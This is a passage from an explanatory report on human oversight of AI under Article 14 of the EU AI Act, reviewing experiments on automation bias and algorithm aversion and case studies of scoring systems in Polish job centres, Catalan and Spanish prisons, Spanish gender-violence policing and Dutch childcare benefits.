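Article 14 names only one cognitive bias, automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier believe the article is the first rule of EU law to mention a cognitive bias explicitly, and they found no explanation for the choice in the Act's drafting history. The article does not mention algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject a machine's advice even when it is better than one's own judgement.

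This may give providers the wrong incentive. A company worried about Article 14 could make its tool present every score as doubtful, so that nobody can accuse it of encouraging blind trust. The recruiter might then ignore good advice as well as bad, which would expose applicants to any prejudices she has. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that lawmakers may have made this choice because they preferred tolerating human mistakes to letting decision-making power shift to machines. That would bring back the autonomy argument, which Article 14 does not mention.

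Article 14 also addresses only one of the two organisations that influence automation bias, the software company. Psychologists have linked the bias to system design, tiredness, workload, training and whether people have to answer for their decisions. The software company controls the screens and the instructions, but the supermarket using the system controls nearly everything else, and Article 26, which covers deployers, does not mention automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier think the two articles can plausibly be read together, so that "necessary competence" includes awareness of the bias and deployers share the duty as far as they control the causes. No court has yet confirmed this reading.

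Even if both organisations have the duty, an authority would struggle to show that either had breached it, because awareness is a state of mind. Courts do assess states of mind, such as criminal intent, but a single bad decision is weak evidence of automation bias. The recruiter may have left the applicant at number 212 because she trusted the score too much, because she was in a hurry, or because she honestly thought the applicant unsuitable. Psychologists usually establish a bias through experiments with many decisions, but repeating the recruiter's work that way would take a lot of time and money. Laux and Ruschemeier therefore expect courts to rely on expert witnesses, who could examine what the company told overseers and check the logs for suspicious timing, such as 380 rejections confirmed in four minutes.

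Another difficulty is that often nobody knows what the right decision would have been. Laux and Ruschemeier use an example in which ten men and ten women apply for a job, and the system selects four of the men and three of the women for interviews. The provider has promised that no group's selection rate will fall below 80 percent of the highest group's rate. The women's rate is 30 percent and the men's is 40 percent, so the women's rate is only 75 percent of the men's and the result fails the provider's test. But the difference is a single applicant, and the overseer may conclude that the choice was fair.

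The overseer is not bound by the provider's 80 percent threshold, because Article 14 concerns fundamental rights, and EU discrimination law depends more on context than on a fixed ratio. If she leaves the shortlist unchanged, a court can hardly attribute her decision to automation bias without first deciding that the shortlist was wrong. This is less of a problem when someone can check the answer later. For example, a steward who stops the wrong man at a football ground will discover the mistake when the man shows his passport.

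### What "effectively" adds

Laux and Ruschemeier see a considerable risk that providers will interpret the duty as requiring only a notice. The tool could display a sentence about automation bias each morning, and the provider could argue that this had enabled the recruiter to be aware of the bias, even if she clicked the sentence away.

They reject that interpretation because Article 14 requires that people can oversee the system *effectively*. In their view, a provider that never checks whether its warnings work has not met this standard. It would not be enough for a recruiter to be present, or even to have read the warning. If overseers turn out to follow the system blindly, that could be evidence of a breach.

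The argument has good support in the text, but a provider could answer that the article requires only that people *can* oversee the system effectively, not that they do. This answer is convincing if the recruiter was careless with a well-designed tool, but much weaker if most recruiters miss obvious errors when they use the tool as instructed, because then the design itself probably prevents effective oversight. The provider could test this before selling the tool by inserting some wrong scores in a trial and counting how many the recruiters catch.

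Laux and Ruschemeier say that testing each oversight arrangement could be the "gold standard", but they doubt that lawmakers or standards bodies would require it for every high-risk system, given the cost. They propose that the harmonised standards instead refer to current research on how people work with AI, perhaps through a checklist that psychologists have verified. Providers, and ideally deployers, would then have to keep up with the evidence on what makes overseers miss errors.

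## What do experiments show about people overseeing AI?

An AI classifies 1,000 scanned certificates as genuine or forged and gets 50 wrong. An overseer then reviews all 1,000 and corrects 60 percent of the errors, but she also reverses 5 percent of the 950 correct answers. That leaves 20 of the original errors and adds about 48 new ones, so the total rises from 50 to about 68.

She changed about 78 answers, or 8 percent, and more than half of those changes were wrong. An inspector who saw only her override rate would miss the problem and might even think she was diligent.

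An overseer reduces errors only if she corrects more answers than she spoils. Suppose the AI gets a share *e* of cases wrong, and the overseer catches a share *c* of those errors but reverses a share *r* of the correct answers. After her review, the share of wrong answers is *e*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *e*)*r*, which is lower than *e* only if *ce* is greater than *r*(1 − *e*). If the AI is wrong in 5 percent of cases, *c* must be more than 19 times *r*. In the example, it is only 12 times *r*.

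| | AI's errors | Errors she misses | Errors she adds | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 50 | 20 | 48 | 68 |
| She catches 90% of errors | 50 | 5 | 48 | 53 |
| She reverses only 1% of correct answers | 50 | 20 | 10 | 30 |
| The AI is worse | 150 | 60 | 43 | 103 |
| The AI is better | 10 | 4 | 50 | 54 |

This overseer would help most by reversing fewer correct answers. If she reversed about 3.2 percent of them, the total number of errors would be the same as without her. Even if she caught every error, reversing 5 percent of the correct answers would mean the total fell only from 50 to 48. The last two rows also show that the same person can reduce errors when the AI is poor and add to them when it is good.

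Simply counting errors gives them all equal weight, which may be wrong. If the overseer clears 30 people falsely accused of forgery but lets through 48 forged certificates that nobody relies on, her work may still be worthwhile.

The figures of 60 and 5 percent are invented, but researchers have measured real ones, mostly in laboratory and online experiments. None of these experiments tested overseers working under Article 14 of the AI Act, which does not yet apply to high-risk systems.

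### Recruiters and bankers in Italy and Germany

The experiment closest to the supermarket's situation comes from the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's science service. *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025) describes how 1,411 hiring and banking professionals chose between applicants, both with and without AI advice.

The applicants were 528 members of the public in Italy and Germany, who did two tasks in February 2023. In one, they had five minutes to add up as many sets of four numbers as they could. In the other, they decided how much they would repay if they received a loan of 100 points, worth €4.30, that turned into 300 points. They could repay anything from nothing to the full 300. The researchers trained AI models on the results to predict who would add up well and who would repay.

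That summer, each professional saw 12 pairs of applicants and picked one from each pair to hire or lend to. They saw each applicant's sex, age, nationality, education, income and an "interview" score from a short questionnaire about motivation and confidence. Recruiters earned more if the person they hired had solved more sums, and bankers earned more if the borrower repaid more.

The experiment compared three groups of professionals. The first group, of 460, had no AI. The second, of 474, had a "fair" AI that did not use sex or nationality. The third, of 477, had a "generic" AI that used both and strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. Each AI graded every applicant overall and on each characteristic it used. The researchers told people which kind of AI they had, and warned those with the generic AI that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

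Despite this warning, the professionals followed the generic AI as often as the fair one and did not rate it less fair. They did not follow either very much. Even when the AI graded one applicant two levels above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance.

This cost them money. On average, the people they chose did as follows.

| | No AI | Fair AI | Generic AI |
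|---|---|---|---|
| Sums solved by people the recruiters hired | 59.1 | 59.9 | 59.9 |
| Sums if recruiters had always followed the AI | – | 61.2 | 64.8 |
| Points repaid by people the bankers lent to | 109.1 | 107.2 | 109.8 |
| Points if bankers had always followed the AI | – | 114.9 | 119.8 |

The professionals without an AI did no better than if they had chosen at random, and having an AI did not improve their choices.

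### What the AI did to discrimination

Without an AI, the professionals favoured women over men and Germans over Italians, although the bankers showed no clear bias by sex and the Italian professionals favoured neither nationality. With the fair AI, the gap between men and women disappeared, but nationality bias remained. With the generic AI, both women and Italians were at a disadvantage.

Although people followed the generic AI's advice only 55 percent of the time, it could change who was at a disadvantage because it consistently pushed in the same direction. Suppose 1,000 pairs each consist of a man and a woman, and the AI always recommends the man. If people follow its advice in 55 percent of cases, they select 550 men and 450 women, even though each of them may have often disagreed with the AI.

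The professionals also tended to choose the types of applicant they had said they favoured before the choices began. The researchers wanted to know whether even a fair AI might help prejudiced people discriminate more precisely. For example, a recruiter prefers men unless a woman is better by at least two points, and a woman worth seven points applies against a man worth six. With a perfectly accurate AI, the recruiter sees the one-point difference and hires the man. Without it, he might misjudge the woman as eight and the man as five, and hire her.

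The experiment did not support this concern. People's preferences influenced their choices about equally with either AI and without one, so the fair AI did not weaken that influence.

Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues conclude in their conference paper, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, that they observed algorithm aversion rather than automation bias. The professionals overrode the fair AI in favour of applicants who matched their own preferences, and followed the generic AI more often when it agreed with them. They rejected much good advice but too little bad advice to prevent discrimination.

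Interviews with 13 of the participants suggest why. They believed they could judge individual circumstances and "soft" qualities better than an AI, and they doubted it could rate an interview. They wanted clearer guidance on when to override it, and complained that they never found out whether their decisions had been right. When their employer's interests conflicted with their view of fairness, they generally put their employer first. A recruiter who thinks this way may not challenge a ranking that disadvantages carers if she believes her company wants people without career gaps.

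### How far the result carries over

*Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (EU Policy Lab, 2025), the Commission's own summary of the experiment, concludes that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination. The experiment supports this fairly well, since the participants were experienced professionals who knew about the bias and were free to ignore the AI. It is much weaker evidence of how large the effect would be in a real company.

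The stakes were small. Recruiters earned about €6 on average from their choices and bankers about €4.40, and nobody lost a real job or loan. Adding numbers also has little to do with running a store, so whatever recruiters know about good managers hardly helps them guess who is quick at sums. The experiment may therefore have made professional judgement look worse than it is.

The AI models were simple too. The researchers trained them on only 528 people and did not check them on a separate set of applicants, so the models may be less accurate than they appeared. The "fair" models simply left out sex and nationality. They still used age, income and education, which could have acted as proxies. The team had first tried a more ambitious method, reweighting the training data as Amsterdam did, but could not get satisfactory results for sex and nationality at once.

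The procedure may also have encouraged people to trust their own judgment. They saw a table of their own preferences shortly before they received the AI's advice, and had only 12 pairs to consider. A recruiter with 400 applications and two hours would have a stronger reason to accept an AI's ranking.

### Doctors who follow wrong advice

Several medical experiments found the opposite tendency. *Automation Bias in Mammography*, by Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, examines how radiologists use AI suggestions when they sort breast X-rays into standard categories, which help doctors decide what to do next but are not diagnoses.

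According to *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), a press release from RSNA, a society of radiologists, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions presented as an AI's. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. The researchers deliberately made 12 of the other 40 wrong.

Inexperienced radiologists chose the right category in almost 80 percent of cases when the AI's suggestion was correct, but in less than 20 percent when it was wrong. Among the most experienced group, who averaged over 15 years' experience, accuracy fell from 82 percent to 45.5 percent. That group had only five members, so its figures are rough.

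Diagnostic Imaging notes that the researchers did not compare these results with the same radiologists' performance without AI. The AI may not account for the whole fall, because the 12 mammograms may have been harder than the rest and the radiologists might have got some of them wrong anyway.

AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports on an eye-tracking study in which the share of cancers that radiologists detected fell from 71 to 39 percent when the AI failed to flag them. The radiologists also looked at those cancers less often and for a shorter time. Apparently the AI's mistake led them to examine less of the evidence, rather than to examine it and then defer to the AI.

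Explanations did not stop a biased AI from reducing clinicians' diagnostic accuracy in an experiment by Sarah Jabbour's team at the University of Michigan, described in AuntMinnie's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*. The systematically biased AI lowered accuracy by over 11 percentage points without explanations and by about nine points when it explained its predictions. A standard AI with explanations improved accuracy by more than four points.

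Another study, reported by RSNA in 2024, compared two kinds of explanation for an AI's advice on chest X-rays. "Local" explanations highlighted the relevant part of the image, while "global" ones showed similar earlier cases. With local explanations, doctors were right in 92.8 percent of cases when the advice was correct, but in only 23.6 percent when it was wrong. They also tended to trust the AI more quickly, whether or not it was right.

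### An experiment in which the combination worked

A study of knee scans in China shows that automation bias can occur even when an AI improves decisions overall. Forty clinicians from 20 hospitals looked for a torn ligament in the same 200 cases twice, two weeks apart, once with an AI's diagnosis and once without. The readings without the AI showed what each clinician would have decided alone.

With the AI, the clinicians' average accuracy rose from 87 to 96 percent. In 833 of the 8,000 readings, clinicians corrected a wrong diagnosis after seeing a correct suggestion from the AI. In 132 readings, they changed a right diagnosis to a wrong one after seeing a wrong suggestion. The AI alone was right in about 91 percent of cases, so clinicians using the AI were more accurate than either clinicians or the AI alone.

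The clinicians whom the AI misled most often also gained the most from it. On average, it misled each non-specialist about 4.5 times and helped them correct 36 diagnoses, compared with 1.6 times and four diagnoses for each specialist. A hospital could take the AI away from non-specialists to eliminate automation bias, but they would then make many more mistakes.

The clinicians had seen examples of the AI's errors and knew that it was unreliable when its stated confidence was low, but its wrong suggestions still misled them in those cases. In interviews with 20 of them afterwards, nobody thought the AI had misled them. This is awkward for Article 14, which relies partly on overseers' awareness of automation bias, because people can know about the bias in general and still not notice when it affects them. Two of the researchers worked for a medical AI company, which is a possible conflict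 of interest.

The table below compares these experiments using the formula from the certificate example. Its last column, calculated from the first two, gives the share of cases the AI would have to get wrong before the doctors' final decisions became better than the AI's own.

| | Doctors right when the AI is wrong | Doctors wrong when the AI is right | Doctors improve on the AI if it is wrong in |
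|---|---|---|---|
| Knee scans | 67% | 0.7% | More than 1% of cases |
| Chest X-rays, local explanations | 24% | 7% | More than 23% |
| Mammograms, most experienced | 46% | 18% | More than 28% |
| Chest X-rays, global explanations | 26% | 15% | More than 36% |
| Mammograms, inexperienced | Under 20% | Just over 20% | More than about 50% |

The knee clinicians did well mainly because they hardly ever rejected a correct suggestion. They caught about two thirds of the AI's errors, only slightly more than the overseer with the certificates, who reversed correct answers about seven times as often as they did.

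The percentages would probably change if the AI's error rate did, because doctors who discover that a system is wrong in a third of cases will become more suspicious, while those who never see an error may stop checking for them. The last column is therefore a rough guide. It also compares the doctors only with the AI, so a doctor who does worse than the AI may still do better with its help than without it.

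### Advice that confirms what people already think

An overseer may trust an AI in some cases and distrust it in others. In *‘Just like I thought’*, Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen (2023) gave Dutch police officers recommendations from a realistic mock-up of a predictive policing system. The officers trusted and followed recommendations that matched their professional intuition. Explaining the recommendations did not affect their trust.

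Officers who rely on their own judgement can correct a faulty recommendation. But if an officer is prejudiced, a fair system cannot easily correct this, because he will accept its advice about people he already suspects and may dismiss it when it points to someone else.

Researchers use the term "selective adherence" for people's tendency to follow advice more readily when it fits a stereotype. In one experiment, participants received a prediction about a teacher's performance that contradicted other evidence. They followed it no more often when it came from an algorithm than when it came from a human expert, so they showed no sign of automation bias in that sense. A second experiment varied the teacher's ethnic background. Participants were more inclined to accept a prediction of poor performance if the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority. Again, the source of the prediction,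 algorithm or person, made no significant difference.

However, a third experiment, with Dutch civil servants, found no selective adherence. It took place soon after a national scandal over discrimination in childcare benefits, which may have made the civil servants more alert to the danger. If so, their behaviour depended partly on the news, and nobody knows how long their alertness lasted.

Selective adherence can create unfairness that a test of the AI alone would miss. Suppose a hiring tool wrongly rejects 25 men and 25 women. The recruiter finds it easier to believe that the men deserved better, so she catches 80 percent of the errors about men but only 40 percent of those about women. She catches 60 percent of the errors overall. Five men and 15 women remain wrongly rejected, although the tool treated the two groups equally.

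A career gap could work the same way. If the recruiter already doubts that people who have been out of work for five years can manage a store, she will see the low score at number 212 as confirmation. She may check the score of someone with an unbroken career much more carefully.

### Are people and AI better together?

*Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a report by the European Data Protection Supervisor, who monitors how EU institutions use personal data, warns that combining people and machines can combine their weaknesses. For instance, human bias can make an algorithm's decisions less consistent. The report lists the belief that such combinations work better among the flawed assumptions about oversight. The reasoning for combining them is that if people and machines make different mistakes, each should be able to correct the other.

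The broadest evidence comes from Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone's 2024 meta-analysis of more than 100 experiments. In-Mind's *Human oversight of AI*, an essay by researchers who study the subject, draws on it to argue that people working with an AI rarely do better than the AI alone. Where the AI is better than human experts, joint decisions may be slightly better than those of people alone, but human involvement tends to make the AI's decisions less accurate. Where people were better than the AI to begin with, the meta-analysis found that the combination tended to outperform either alone.

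The essay's example of a hospital AI shows why this is difficult. The AI diagnoses 90 percent of cases correctly, and doctors 80 percent. Suppose these are yes-or-no diagnoses and the two make mistakes independently. In 100 cases, the doctor and the AI will disagree about 26 times, and the AI will be right in 18 of these cases and the doctor in eight. The doctor will make the results worse if she always insists on her own diagnosis and add nothing if she always defers to the AI, so to help she has to recognise the eight cases in which she is right and the AI is wrong.

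She could do that if she had information the AI lacked, such as something the patient had told her, or if both she and the AI knew how certain they were. In another experiment, radiologists did better when they learned more about the patient, but an AI's predictions did not consistently help them. They gave the AI too little weight compared with their own judgement. They also overlooked that they and the AI were partly relying on the same evidence, so agreement with the AI was weaker confirmation than they thought. The researchers concluded that, unless radiologists stopped making these mistakes, it would usually be best to give each case to either a person or the AI, not both.

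For the supermarket, this could mean that the tool checks whether applicants have the required certificates and the recruiter judges career gaps. This division may conflict with the law, because automatically rejecting an applicant who lacks a certificate could still be a solely automated decision. It would also remove the second check that lawmakers wanted for high-risk systems.

The experiments in the meta-analysis mostly measured performance, not fairness or the other purposes of oversight. The In-Mind essay reports strong evidence that people are more willing to accept AI when a human is involved. It adds that this is dangerous if the person contributes nothing, because the public may trust a system that is no better than it would be without that person.

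### Why the results differ

Part of the disagreement comes from how researchers set up their experiments. Dratsch and colleagues planted wrong suggestions, so a radiologist who followed the AI in those cases showed automation bias. In the Joint Research Centre's experiment, following the AI would usually have been the better choice, so a recruiter who ignored it showed algorithm aversion. The same person could show both. The most experienced radiologists followed many wrong suggestions, and they also chose the wrong category in 18 percent of cases when the suggestion was correct.

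The task also matters. A trained person can check a scan for a torn ligament, but a CV does not show how well an applicant will perform. Recruiters who cannot verify an AI's advice have little to compare it with except their own beliefs about what makes a good employee. This may be why preferences had so much influence in the hiring and lending experiment.

Expertise generally helps, but only if it is relevant. The most experienced radiologists resisted wrong suggestions better than beginners, and specialists in knee injuries were harder to mislead than other clinicians. The recruiters and bankers were also professionals, most with at least three years' experience, but their expertise did not help them predict who would do well at the researchers' tasks. Experience can also make people more confident without making them more accurate, especially if they never learn how their decisions turned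 out.

Research on predicting crime illustrates the value of immediate feedback. In 2018, Julia Dressel and Hany Farid found that untrained people recruited online could predict reoffending about as well as COMPAS, a tool that American courts use. But the participants learned after every prediction whether it had been right. When other researchers withheld this information, people did worse than the algorithm. Judges and recruiters do not normally get such feedback.

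The European Data Protection Supervisor notes that people may also hesitate to override a system because they fear the consequences if it turns out to have been right. Participants in most experiments did not face that risk. If the recruiter hires the applicant ranked 212th and she does badly, a manager may ask why the recruiter ignored the tool, whereas a recruiter who followed the ranking could blame the software for a bad hire. Experiments without this risk may therefore underestimate how readily staff would follow an AI at work.

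### Do better models make oversight easier?

Most of the AI in these experiments was much less capable than today's leading models, and in some cases the researchers made up the AI's suggestions. Studies with large language models are starting to appear. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a preprint from August 2025, tested doctors who had been trained in using AI and could choose whether to consult the model. Despite the training and the choice, those who received some erroneous recommendations made less accurate diagnoses than those who received error-free ones. Researchers are now testing remedies, for example in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a trial with 72 doctors.

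Language models may also make an overseer's work harder because they can produce a fluent paragraph about why a career gap makes someone unsuitable, rather than just a score of 64. The In-Mind essay warns that people find it harder to recognise wrong outputs as systems become more advanced, partly because those outputs are often persuasive.

Better models also make fewer mistakes, which is good for the people affected but leaves less for an overseer to correct. If the AI is wrong in 5 percent of cases, she improves overall accuracy only if the share of errors she catches is more than 19 times the share of correct answers she reverses. If it is wrong in 1 percent, the share she catches must be more than 99 times as large. At that error rate, an overseer who catches 60 percent of the errors can reverse at most six of every 1,000 correct answers. The knee clinicians, who had the best results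 of any group here, reversed about seven.

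## What happens in public offices and firms that use such systems?

Participants in an experiment can concentrate on the AI's advice, while staff in a job centre or a prison also have a queue of cases and a manager, and their mistakes affect real people. The best-documented systems in use predate the AI Act, and several are simple scoring tables. Some may not count as AI under the Act, whose definition excludes software that only applies rules written by people. But in each case a computer produced a score or a recommendation, and people were supposed to use their own judgement as well.

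### Polish job centres

From 2014 to 2019, job centres in Poland used a program that sorted unemployed people into three "profiles", which determined what help they could get. According to AlgorithmWatch's *Poland*, 2 to 5 percent were in the first profile, meant for people who could find work quickly. About two thirds were in the second, which gave access to the widest range of support. Around 30 percent were in the third, for people with serious difficulties such as addiction or chronic disease, and job centres had little to offer them.

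The program based the profile on 24 questions. It took the answers to eight of them, including the unemployed person's age, sex and time out of work, from existing records. A counsellor asked the other 16 in an interview and ticked the closest answers on a list that the person did not see. The program then added up the points for each answer and recommended a profile.

Counsellors could change the profile but hardly ever did. In *Changing social citizenship through information technology*, Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska cite 2015 ministry data showing that counsellors changed 0.58 percent of profiles. Nearly half of counsellors had changed at least one, so many knew how. Other estimates are higher, but still below 4 percent.

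Counsellors had to type a justification only if they rejected the recommendation, and an on-screen message warned them that the system recorded every change. AlgorithmWatch reports that staff mostly lacked the time to consider decisions in detail and feared trouble with their supervisors if someone later questioned a change. In 2014 there were on average 234 unemployed people per counsellor. The average interview that December took 5.2 minutes, or about 20 seconds per question.

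*How Context Matters*, a study of the Polish system, argues that earlier research focused on people's cognitive limitations. It identifies four other kinds of influence on how staff oversee a system: policy, the organisation, professionalism and the technology.

The override rate also does not include what counsellors did before the program calculated anything. One question was about what made it hard for the person to take up work, and homelessness was not among the 22 possible answers. Some counsellors told Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska that they ticked "too much competition" or a lack of job-search skills instead. Another approach was to make sure that a homeless person ended up in the third profile whatever the score. Staff therefore had more influence than 0.58 percent suggests, though this did not necessarily benefit the person.

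### How officials turned the law into points

The Polish statute required help appropriate to a person's needs. A ministerial regulation listed 15 factors to consider, such as "readiness to adapt to labour market requirements", but did not specify how much each should count. A team of ministry officials and job centre staff chose the questions and the initial points by discussion, without statistical analysis. They had a first version of the program in January 2013, more than a year before parliament passed the law it was supposed to apply.

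In the questionnaire, "readiness to adapt" became a question about what the person would do to find work. Possible answers included commuting for more than an hour and a half each way and taking a job without a contract. The ministry's handbook treated every answer except "I'm not ready to do anything" as a sign of the right attitude. Polish labour law requires a written contract, so the handbook counted willingness to give up a legal protection in a person's favour.

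A statistician then adjusted the formula to put 20 percent of people in the first profile, 60 percent in the second and 20 percent in the third, shares the ministry had chosen in advance. The ministry later changed its target to 15, 70 and 15 percent without consulting parliament or the public, although it estimated in its own documents that this would affect hundreds of thousands of people. A counsellor could move one single mother into the second profile but could not change a threshold that put thousands of others in the third.

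Sztandar-Sztanderska, Kotnarowski and Zieleńska (2021), in *Are the algorithms misleading?*, concluded that the program for profiling unemployed people failed basic methodological standards. The data about unemployed people were unreliable, and the designers had misapplied a psychometric model and fitted the formula to their assumptions rather than to the results of analysis. These flaws make it harder to argue that counsellors rarely changed the profiles because the profiles were good.

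### How the profiling ended

The ministry kept the questions and points secret until Panoptykon, a Polish digital rights group, won access to them in court. In a government survey of 327 job centres in spring 2016, 44.6 percent said profiling did not help them direct support better, and 80.1 percent wanted the rules changed.

Poland's Supreme Audit Office found that in most of the job centres it inspected, unemployed people had trouble understanding some of the questions, and that the suggested answers were open to interpretation. The office thought this could lead to people being given the wrong profile, according to a government memorandum submitted to the Sejm, the lower house of parliament. AlgorithmWatch says the auditors also saw a risk of discrimination. The program scored women differently from men, and single mothers, people with disabilities and rural residents were more likely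 to be placed in the third profile.

In June 2018 Poland's Constitutional Tribunal, in *The management of assistance intended for the unemployed* (2018), struck down the provision that let a minister regulate the profiling of unemployed people. The Tribunal objected largely to the form of the rules, because parliament itself should have specified in the statute which personal data job centres could use. It did not find the lack of a separate appeal against a profile unconstitutional, but it notified parliament and the minister of gaps in the procedure.

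The Polish government could have moved the rules into the statute but instead abolished profiling, which ended in June 2019. Flaszyńska (2020) writes in *Profilowanie pomocy dla osoby bezrobotnej* that profiling had become a routine step by then. According to the OECD, Poland replaced the 2004 employment act, under which the profiling took place, with a new one in 2025.

### What an override rate can prove

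Suppose a system is wrong in 10 percent of cases and staff change 1 percent of its outputs. Even if every change is right, they correct only a tenth of its errors. More generally, if the system is wrong in a share *e* of cases and staff change a share *o*, they correct at most *o*/*e* of the errors. The table applies this to the Polish rate of 0.58 percent and to a rate of 5 percent.

| If the system is wrong in | Changing 0.58% of outputs corrects at most | Changing 5% of outputs corrects at most |
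|---|---|---|
| 0.5% of cases | All errors | All errors |
| 1% | 58% of errors | All errors |
| 5% | 12% | All errors |
| 10% | 6% | 50% |
| 20% | 3% | 25% |
| 40% | 1% | 13% |

An override rate can also show that staff are introducing errors. If a system is wrong in 2 percent of cases and staff override it in 5 percent, at least three in every five overrides must have replaced a correct result with a wrong one.

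Both calculations require the system's true error rate, which organisations rarely know. Without it, a rate of 0.58 percent could mean that counsellors approved thousands of wrong profiles or that there was hardly anything to correct. Unlike Amsterdam with Smart Check, the Polish job centres could not find out which was true, because nobody had defined the "right" profile independently of the formula, and the formula partly reflected how many people the ministry wanted in each group.

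### RisCanvi in Catalan prisons

Catalonia introduced the RisCanvi program in 2009 to estimate, among other things, how likely prisoners are to reoffend, harm themselves or fail to return from temporary leave. Psychologists, social workers and other professionals interview each prisoner every six months and enter the results. RisCanvi has a short version with 10 items and a complete one with 43. It then calculates whether the risk is low, medium or high, which staff consider when they decide on parole, leave and transfers between prisons.

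About 100 "validators" check whether the calculated level fits the prisoner and can change it. AlgorithmWatch's *In Catalonia, the RisCanvi algorithm helps decide whether inmates are paroled* quotes Jordi Camps, an official in the Catalan justice department, who estimated that they agreed with the level "in 95% of cases, if not more".

RisCanvi's error rate is better documented than that of the Polish program. According to an official 2014 report, the system rated 77 percent of the prisoners who went on to reoffend as medium or high risk, and 57 percent of those who did not as low risk. Of all the prisoners it rated medium or high risk, 82 percent did not reoffend. These figures are consistent with each other if about 11 percent of prisoners reoffended, which for 1,000 prisoners gives roughly the following result.

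| | Reoffended | Did not reoffend |
|---|---|---|
| Rated medium or high | 85 | 383 |
| Rated low | 25 | 507 |

By this count, 408 ratings turned out to be wrong. The validators changed 50 ratings, so they could have corrected at most about one in eight of the wrong ones.

But this is a harsh way to judge a risk rating. Prisoners rated medium or high reoffended almost four times as often as those rated low, so the ratings contained useful information. A validator cannot know which of the 468 people with a raised risk will be among the 85 who reoffend. The comparison is rough because Camps gave his estimate for a later version of the system.

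Eticas, one of two firms that published audits in 2024, interviewed prisoners, lawyers and psychologists and examined public data on 3,600 people released in 2015. It found "substantial deficiencies" in RisCanvi's reliability and concluded that prisoners did not know the system, and that many staff neither trusted it nor had training in how it worked. Eticas's head, Gemma Galdon Clavell, told Euronews that nobody measured how staff dealt with the system's suggestions (Desmarais, in *Algorithm used in Catalan prisons has ‘substantial deficiencies,’ audit finds*), so Camps's 95 percent is probably best treated as an official's impression.

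The other firm, Dribia, had access to the justice ministry's data for 2015 to 2020. It found no serious discrimination by age, sex or nationality, but the system underestimated the risk that women and young people would harm themselves. Dribia recommended replacing RisCanvi with a modern AI system or at least evaluating the current models. In reply to Eticas's criticism, Antonio Andrés Pueyo, one of RisCanvi's creators, said the system had changed a great deal since 2015. He also pointed out that those in charge can shift the balance between releasing people who reoffend and detaining people who would not have. A validator who reviews individual cases cannot set that balance.

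According to AlgorithmWatch, a prisoner who disagrees with a RisCanvi rating has little chance of appealing against it because judges consider that the prison administration made the decision. If RisCanvi counts as AI under the Act, it is probably high-risk, but as an existing public-sector system it would have until August 2030 to comply.

### When judges trust the table more than the staff

Prisons in the rest of Spain use a much older tool to help decide on temporary leave. Researchers developed this risk table in 1993 from a sample of almost 1,500 prisoners. It combines ten factors, including drug dependency, previous offences and the distance from the prison to where the prisoner would spend the leave. It gives the maximum risk to any prisoner from outside the EU who has no ties to Spain, whatever their other scores, although the sample contained only 83 such people.

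A board of prison staff makes a recommendation on each request, and judges have the final say. If the board departs from the table, it must give special reasons. Civio's *Spanish prisons use a 30-year-old algorithm to decide on temporary releases* examines 250 provincial court rulings from 2024 that referred to the table. In 206 of them the court relied on the table's result, and in 37 of those it did so against the board's recommendation. This sample doesn't show how often courts rely on the table overall, because Civio searched for rulings that mentioned it. But it does show that a court may follow the table even when the board has departed from it.

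Counting how often decisions match the table does not show how often staff followed it. Ana Gordaliza, a social educator who attends board meetings, told Civio that staff often use the table to give "a slightly scientific whitewash" to a decision they have already made. When the board considers a foreign prisoner ready for leave, she said, it leaves the table out and writes more about the person's circumstances.

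Civio reported in March 2025 that the table's formula had never changed. The prison administration said no reform was under way.

### Violence against women in Spain

Since 2009, police in the Basque Country have used a 20-question scale called EPV to assess men reported for violence against their partners. They introduced it partly because too few officers could assess such cases. The police send the score to court with their report, and a judge decides, sometimes within an hour, whether to forbid the man from approaching the woman.

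The developers built the scale from 1,081 cases that the police had already classified as severe or less severe. In *Judging the algorithm*, Valdivia, Hyde-Vaamonde and García Marcos (2024) recalculated how the scale performed on those cases at the threshold the developers chose.

| | Scored as severe | Scored as less severe |
|---|---|---|
| Severe cases | 129 | 140 |
| Less severe cases | 151 | 661 |

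The scale missed more than half of the severe cases. It was right in 73 percent of all cases, but labelling every case "less severe" would have been right in 75 percent. More than one in six of the cases it scored as less severe were in fact severe, so a low score should give a judge little reassurance. These figures measure how well the scale reproduced the police's own classification, not how well it predicted later attacks.

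One judge did notice a mistake. A woman whom Valdivia and colleagues call María had reported her ex-husband in 2018, and the scale rated the risk as low. He had not threatened to kill her, but he walked around her home, rang her entryphone and stalked her and her daughter. The scale's questions did not cover this behaviour, but the judge considered the risk high.

The judge had information that the scale lacked and the authority to act on it. But he told the researchers that he had repeatedly tried and failed to find out what the scores were based on, and that a defence lawyer could always point out that the police had assessed the risk as low. Nobody has published how often Basque judges depart from the score. The scale was still in use when Valdivia and colleagues called for an urgent independent assessment in 2024.

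Spain's national system, VioGén, uses 35 factors to calculate a woman's risk of further violence, and the police use the result to plan her protection. Officers can overrule it, but officials told The New York Times in 2024 that officers accepted its result about 95 percent of the time. The newspaper also reported that Lobna Hemid's husband killed her after VioGén had rated her risk as low. A single death cannot show how accurate the system is, since some women rated low risk will be attacked even if the ratings are sound. But an officer who wrongly accepts a low rating may leave a woman without protection, while one who wrongly raises it mainly takes up police time and restricts a man who posed less danger. Two police forces with the same override rate could therefore do very different amounts of good, depending on which ratings they change.

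### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

From 2013 to 2019, the Dutch tax administration used a self-learning model to score childcare benefit applications for the risk of errors or fraud, and an employee then reviewed those with high scores. For part of that time, one of the model's indicators was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality.

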